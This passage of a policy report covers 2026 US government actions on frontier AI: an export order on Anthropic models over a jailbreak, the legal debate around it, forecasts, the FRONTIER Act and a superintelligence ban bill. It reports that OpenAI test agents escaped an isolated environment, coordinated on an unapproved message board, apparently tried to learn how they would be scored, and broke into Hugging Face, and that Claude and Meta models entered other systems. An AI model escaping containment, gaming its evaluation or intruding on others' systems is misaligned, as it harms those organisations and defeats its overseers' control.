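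Anthropic added that its own staff, outside testers and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of prohibited capabilities. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if the one thing it permits is dangerous enough. But if Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anybody.

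The public evidence does not settle this. Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, and no independent body published a finding. Amazon's account is also hard to weigh because the company had conflicting interests. As a major investor in Anthropic and the supplier of much of its computing power, Amazon had reasons not to exaggerate, but it also sells AI models of its own.

The export order was poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it and the letter's terms would still have let American criminals use Fable. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch and then disabled it within a day of one company's complaint.

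#### What an is-informed letter does

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the chip controls, can send a single company such a letter saying that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without public notice or consultation.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the bureau has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters tend to come before a published rule on the same subject. The June letter was broader than earlier ones, which had concerned particular customers who might be helping to develop weapons. It covered nearly everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it.

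The letter meets Floyd's test of securitisation. It was also the strongest action the American government had yet taken against a domestic model because of what the model could do. Biden's order had only required companies to report to the government, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had punished the company for its caution rather than for what its models could do.

### From shutdown to release

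The government loosened the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the order for Anthropic's foreign staff and for certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline (Fortune, 2026).

On the same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said officials had asked for it. Nobody had sent OpenAI a letter or cited a law. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the company permission for a broad release.

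Lutnick withdrew the export order on Anthropic on 30 June. He wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

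In Leicht's account, Anthropic persuaded the officials by explaining its classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. If so, the officials accepted an imperfect safeguard once they understood it. A calmer process might have reached the same outcome without an 18-day shutdown.

This result counts partly against both sides of the argument about warning shots. The government acted within a day of hearing about a possible danger, far faster than Yudkowsky or Soares had given reason to expect. But it chose a measure that affected the wrong people and reversed it in less than three weeks, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction that governments would react wrongly in some way nobody foresaw.

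### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, allowing lawyers to examine its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

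Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities might interest the intelligence services covered by the regulation. But it finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The requirement applies even to a Canadian programmer, although the regulation concerns people such as Russian intelligence officers.

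It is harder to say what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, it has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The rule exists because people can leave the country with what they have learned, and it applies when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national.

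| What a foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably, if the weights are controlled technology |
| An answer that helps to build a controlled item | Arguably, because "technology" includes information necessary to develop such items |
| The ability to send the model questions | Doubtful on the bureau's own earlier interpretations |

The weights are the easiest case, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, and ordinary customers receive only text. A control on weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

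*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government its best argument about Fable's answers. If Fable gave a foreigner instructions for a cyberattack, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology. A ban on all use would then be a justified precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. Rozenshtein considered the government's legal authority plausible, unlike its authority for trying to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

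Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick's letter covered the models rather than particular answers, and it identified no controlled item that the answers would help develop. The bureau wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown also counts three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export.

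The government could reply that access lets a rival copy a model through "distillation", in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If that laborious process does not count as a release, distillation probably should not either.

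The remote-access bill, which the House passed in January 2026, supports the same conclusion, because it would give the bureau a power that Lutnick assumed it already had when he wrote his letter.

On balance, the critics' argument about ordinary users is more convincing. Rozenshtein's theory about dangerous answers is clever, but it would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead have published a temporary control covering any model above certain technical limits. Every developer would then have known whether the control applied to it, and the government could not have singled out one company by letter. Rozenshtein writes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

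#### A customer sues

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable overnight, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

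Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. It is a fairly natural fit for an order that switches off a leading product worldwide, since Congress was not considering chatbots when it legislated in 2018.

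Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the main thing the company wanted a judge to cancel.

Rasser, a former technology executive who now works on security policy, wants Congress to settle the matter with a statute. He would create an independent agency to review models for 30 days before release, and to check urgent claims within 72 hours. It would have a range of remedies:

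- a repair and closer monitoring, for a narrow jailbreak
- limits on who can use the model, for a moderate danger
- a temporary restriction, for a serious danger that the safeguards do not contain
- an emergency order, for an acute threat to national security

Under Rasser's proposal, the government would have to prove its case in writing, and a restriction would lapse if officials missed a deadline. He thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already know the model from its earlier review. His reasoning is more convincing for a specific claim like Amazon's than for a danger nobody had tested before. Money is another obstacle, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he would build on, has about 30 staff and since 2024 has received about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

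### Two forecasts

In November 2025, 72 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) collectively gave a 10% chance that the government would have formal power before 2028 to veto the deployment of frontier AI.

The June executive order does not give the government that power. A developer can legally refuse to show its model to anyone and release it the same day.

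The export order came closer to a veto. For 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully provide Fable to foreigners without permission, and officials could have refused a licence indefinitely. That could reasonably be called a veto, but "formal veto power" suggests a standing authority over new models in general. The order applied to two models from one company, left Anthropic legally free to serve Americans, and rested on a doubtful reading of the law.

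The letter could not have created a new power, because the Commerce Department either already had it under the 2018 law, years before Metaculus opened the question in June 2025, or never had it. The answer was therefore probably still "no" in early December 2026, with more than a year to run. The 10% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.01 if the final answer is "no" and 0.81 if it is "yes". After June, 10% looks rather low, because the government has shown that it wants to be able to stop a release and Congress might grant the missing authority.

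The other forecast, from January, gave a 37% chance of a new federal AI safety requirement in 2026. It comes from a very small play-money market on Manifold, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which copies the rules of a Metaculus question but not its forecast. A "yes" requires a law or executive order made during 2026 that imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or user of AI, such as compulsory tests, incident reports or limits on access. The requirement must depend on a model's general level of ability, not on a particular use, and rules on government purchasing do not count.

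| Event | Could the company lawfully refuse? | A formal veto? | A new requirement by law or executive order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No | No, because it is voluntary |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | No, unless it won in court | Arguably, over foreign users of two models | No, because it is neither a law nor an executive order |
| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | Yes | No | No |

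The export order's short life does not matter, since under the rules the government only had to introduce a requirement. In substance, the letter limited access in order to prevent misuse, which is on the list. It does not count because a cabinet secretary issued it under an old statute and because it named two products instead of a level of ability. Unless Congress or the president acts in the last weeks of December, the 37% forecast will score about 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast but worse than a more confident "no" would have scored.

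Both questions therefore seem likely to resolve "no", even though the government took a leading model off the market and held back another that year. The questions required formal powers because those are easier to verify, so the forecasts are poor evidence of how much influence officials would have in practice.

### Pressure instead of a licence

In August 2026 Leicht argued that the government no longer needed a formal power to influence releases. In his account, officials tell a developer that they would like a say in a release, and the developer agrees without ever finding out whether they could have forced it. It agrees partly because it fears something worse and partly because it is also alarmed by what it has built. He cited OpenAI's delay with GPT-5.6 and an earlier occasion when officials stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations. After the export order, he wrote,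 no sane developer would risk simply releasing a frontier model again.

The logic can be put as a small calculation. Let D be the cost of waiting for approval, S the cost of a shutdown like Anthropic's, and p the chance that ignoring officials leads to one. The company does better to wait if

D < p × S.

OpenAI waited 12 days and Anthropic lost 18. If every lost day costs the same, waiting is the better choice only if p is more than 12/18, or about 67%. The real threshold is lower because a shutdown costs far more per day than a late launch. Paying customers such as Legion lose a product they already depend on and may not come back. If the government's review runs alongside tests the company would do anyway, D falls almost to zero, and even a slight risk of punishment is enough to justify waiting. Sacks had fought for a 30-day review period so that the review would not hold up releases. By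 keeping the delay short, he may also have made it harder for a company to justify refusing.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the steps together amounted to a licence, though no single one created it. He called the export order a stark contradiction of the executive order's clause on licensing. The two did not conflict legally, because the clause left other powers intact, but that would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

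A developer's compliance does not prove that it was coerced. OpenAI had asked for compulsory testing three weeks before it delayed GPT-5.6, and all the leading American developers except Meta already let the government test models under voluntary agreements. Altman's "bad news" remark is better evidence of coercion, because it shows that OpenAI would have launched sooner if officials had not asked it to wait. But that delay and one shutdown are only two cases, and no developer has yet refused to comply, so Leicht's claim that none will dare to is still a prediction.

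If he is right, this informal veto is in some ways stronger than a licence. A licensing agency has to publish a standard, meet deadlines and give reasons that a court can review, but when an official asks for a delay by telephone, the company has no decision to appeal against. The veto is also more fragile, because it depends on the companies' belief that refusing would harm them, and a court victory for one of them could quickly change that belief.

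Leicht expects control to ratchet up, with each scare producing an excessive restriction that officials then soften but do not entirely remove. The events of June fit this fairly well, since the export order disappeared but the practice of asking before a release continued. The pattern is close to what Convergence Analysis meant by soft nationalisation, although Leicht pays more attention to who gains within the government. He argues that once the threshold for covered models is secret, the NSA can always say that only people with security clearances can judge them.

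He would spread the power around rather than oppose government control outright. His proposals are to keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and pass a modest law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act. He also wants independent evaluators to become better at testing than the NSA. That would weaken the agency's best argument for doing the work alone, provided the government gave outsiders enough information to prove they were better.

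### The framework nobody published

The administration finished its voluntary framework almost on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but would not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House then decided to keep the framework secret.

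De Mooy wrote that week that such a document should make clear to developers, customers and members of Congress which abilities make a model "covered", when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end. It should also cover how the government picks trusted partners, how a company can appeal, and what officials will tell the public. By her count, about 100 organisations already had early access under unpublished criteria. She would make release the default when time runs out, so that officials who wanted to keep blocking a model would have to cite a law and give reasons. That change would do the most to stop a voluntary review from becoming a veto.

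There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because an adversary who knew exactly which hacking tests a model had to fail to escape review could train it to fail them. But this does not justify hiding the length of a review or the route of appeal, and the largest developers had seen the document anyway. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* on 9 September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published. The White House had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. Those developers have particular reason to want to see the rules, because the classifiers that rescued Fable would not help them, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

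The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as one unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This mattered in practice for Britain, whose testers had only just regained access to American models.

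Trump had meanwhile turned to a different arrangement, a one-page accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations of their models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes him describing it as "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House published some deadlines for the accord on 3 December, after a meeting with the signatories. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and "will aim to" have a board committee at each company review compliance by 31 January 2027.

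## Second half of 2026: incidents, a task force and bills in Congress

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after the US government lifted its export order on Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the court complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

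In June, a weakness that had apparently harmed nobody led to an export order within about a day. In July, an OpenAI system attacked another company, but no federal agency publicly ordered OpenAI to stop anything. Officials and outside experts began by asking questions.

### The investigations

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that the attackers seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they would be scored on the test. METR has no legal powers, so it could see only what OpenAI allowed. Later that month, OpenAI admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

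Other cases soon came out. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists four more services that OpenAI's system had accessed, three organisations whose systems Claude models had entered during tests, and a company that a Meta model had hacked. These cases made it hard to treat the problem as one developer's accident. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in early September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the AI bills already before them.

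The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an inquiry over the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

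The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can address AI safety without a new law, but only where a company has misled or harmed consumers. If a company tells customers that it tests its models in sealed environments and those environments turn out not to be sealed, it may be deceiving them. The subpoenas partly overlap with the reporting duty that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the commission is seeking information only after incidents have occurred.

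### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community, because the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

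Both claims rest on general laws. American criminal law on hacking mainly punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so it is hard to apply when agents "take dangerous actions that no human directed", a phrase from an OpenAI blog post quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In a nuisance case, a judge can consider the danger a business creates without finding that anyone intended a break-in.

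CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted one violation per incident, the bill would be

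80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading message to a customer. Bonta's other requests matter more. He wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to order secure testing environments and proper monitoring. A state judge would then have more say over how OpenAI tests its models than any federal agency has.

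OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support this. The reply is weaker against the claim about misleading statements, because that claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

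### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump played down the dangers of AI in September. On the 14th he called fears that it would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On the 22nd he told the UN General Assembly that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. At the end of the month he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

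On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Ferguson's commission is investigating AI companies, which the force also consults.

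The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Its subjects include banking, energy, transport, water and biological threats. Under its charter, it will reportedly also consider whether the law should again require AI laboratories to report to the government, this time about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

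The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes a body that will look for better ways to use the government's existing authority. Counting from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027, and until then there is little to judge the force by.

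Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry, and cites the risk models that banks worked out with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. American bank supervisors can also inspect a bank's books and restrict its business, so the comparison implies stricter oversight than he may have intended. He also argues that moving fast is a protection, since "the risk of not being first is high".

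Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a publicity exercise. A temporary task force shows less awareness of AI as a security matter than a permanent office would, but the choice of an intelligence chief to run it is a clear sign that the White House regards AI as one.

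Trump's language softened a little in November. Reuters reported that early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he meant voluntary guardrails, like those in the accord he had signed with six companies in September. In nine weeks he had gone from calling the danger a hoax to saying it needed managing, but he had placed no new duty on any developer.

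### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. As in Birkland's cases, they had prepared the remedy before the shock. They had published a 269-page draft of a larger AI package on 4 June, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

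| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
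| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened. Serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and probably many of the other cases it later described to Bonta.

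The bill fixes two weaknesses of earlier American rules. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and it covers models that a company uses only internally, which the June executive order had largely left out. But officials can only raise the compute threshold, not lower it, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used better algorithms to train with less compute than the threshold.

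#### Private verifiers

The most unusual part of the bill is a market in private inspectors, which it calls independent verification organisations. It works like this:

1. An organisation applies to the Commerce Department for a licence. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would assess a developer.
2. A very large developer hires it and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
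3. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it sends its findings to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. If it concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

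A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. A developer that violates an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have restricted Anthropic's models on that ground only with a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophe and, after 45 days, a written finding. He might still have tried to use export law by giving another reason.

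Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the verifier model, argues that no legislature can write technical rules that keep up with AI, but that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. It also wants the government to be able to press companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Developers hire the verifiers, so they might choose lenient ones. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier loses its licence if the models it assessed turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had recommended the right repairs and the developer ignored them. This would work well if failures were frequent, but if disasters are very rare, a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anything exposed it.

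*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X, supports national rules in principle but raises the opposite concern. It argues that if only a few organisations qualify to carry out assessments, developers could wait months for one, and the shortage would act as a ban. The article reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill, and that Gottheimer prefers compulsory government review. His plan would avoid the conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit many more people who can test such models.

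The bill would also override some state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the June draft's version of this idea a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer groups disliked it too. The FRONTIER Act would override less than opponents of the draft had feared. It would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but would leave general laws in place. Bonta's claims rest on general laws, so they could probably have gone ahead under the Act.

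In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, inspections could easily start as late as the second half of 2028. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

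Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to stop the most advanced AI instead of inspecting it. They announced their bill on 3 September, citing the escaped agents, and unveiled it on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This licensing would be much stricter than what Sam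 Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

It is hard to prove that a system is superintelligent before it does something terrible, so the bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics. There are six, and one is enough. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
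- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The list makes the ban easier to enforce but much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that in September the sponsors said existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the bill would outlaw products already in use. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

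This objection is strong against the drafting but weaker against the aim, since the sponsors do want today's leading developers to stop. Some people at those companies agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

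Opponents mostly point to China. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) that China was unlikely to stop if the United States did. Gary Marcus, who in 2023 had proposed an approval process for AI similar to the one for drugs, found parts of the bill defensible but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them. Whether that is reckless depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, because someone who expects superintelligence to escape anybody's control would see little benefit in building it first.

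### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI had decided few races, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

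This favours narrower bills. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because AI already helps with a great deal of ordinary research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions the term once without defining it.

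Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits look more likely to pass. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made a similar prediction to Saxena's audience in September, saying that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. Bills that have not passed by early January lapse with the old Congress, so Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce theirs. Democratic committee chairs could then replace the private verifiers with Gottheimer's government review. The law firm WilmerHale also expects hearings and subpoenas, which do not need the president's signature.

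Sanders went further in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. The speech is a clear example of what the Copenhagen School calls a securitising move, and the new Congress will be part of its audience.

### December's findings

On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the network had no planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through it.

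The institute, which still has no legal power over developers, published these results after both models were on sale.

The other findings concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. Cryptographers who examined the result told Fortune that it was very far from a practical attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

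Two days later the NSA urged everyone who runs sensitive military and intelligence systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Its advice, listed in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, includes inventorying existing cryptography and buying equipment that can switch to new algorithms later. The ability to switch matters because AI may find weaknesses in the new standards too. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

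On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI made more of the reason public. They jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

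No American law clearly required the companies to go to the government first, so their decision to do so is good evidence for the voluntary approach. But this was an easy case, because both companies depend on the cryptography they had weakened, and disclosure did not stop them from training or selling anything. A developer whose own agents have escaped has much more reason to delay.

### From event to act

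| Event | Official response | Delay | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 75 days | Task force with no stated powers |
| OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | California's lawsuit, 16 November | 118 days | Request for a court order under general law |
| METR's estimate, 5 November | Casar's call for a ban | 1 day | Post by one legislator |
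| Anthropic's cryptography paper, 30 November | NSA's advice, 2 December | 2 days | Guidance to users of cryptography |
| British cyber tests, 1 December | None public by 5 December | | |

Some of these delays are uncertain. Trump created the task force after weeks of public alarm about AI as well as the July attack. The NSA had heard from the companies privately before it published its advice, so it probably took longer than two days to respond.

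The quickest responses required nothing of AI developers. June's export order was quick and severe, but in that case a product was on sale to foreigners and Lutnick had an export law he could invoke. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and one of the models had not been released, so export law was less applicable. Only the lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry could lead to an order on how a developer must run its tests, and neither had done so by early December.

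## Signs of awareness in 2021 and 2026 compared

Indicators that cover both 2021 and 2026 show a more uneven rise in official awareness of AI than the export order, the lawsuits and the new task force might suggest. AI came up far more often in Congress and moved up the intelligence agencies' list of concerns, but federal spending on AI contracts hardly changed.

| Indicator | 2021 or nearest | Latest |
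|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in US congressional committee reports | about 74 (2021–22) | 136 (2023–24) |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 102 (2025) |
| Place in the US annual threat assessment | Part of "emerging technology", one of six transnational issues | Leading item in one of three main categories (2026) |
| Federal AI contracts, about three-quarters of them for defence | about $0.77 billion | $0.81 billion (2024) |
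| State bodies that test frontier models | None in the US or Britain | One in each, the American one with about 30 staff |

### Talk in legislatures

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted the legislative sessions in 75 countries and territories whose minutes contain the words "artificial intelligence". The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 level. The report plots 2021 on a chart without giving its value, so figures for the US Congress allow a better comparison. Congressional committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in 2023–24, 83.8% more than in 2021–22, which implies about 74 mentions (136 / 1.838) in the earlier period.

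The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 102 in 2025. National security and defence was the second most common subject, after AI governance in general. The share of witnesses from industry, which includes companies Congress might regulate, rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10%.

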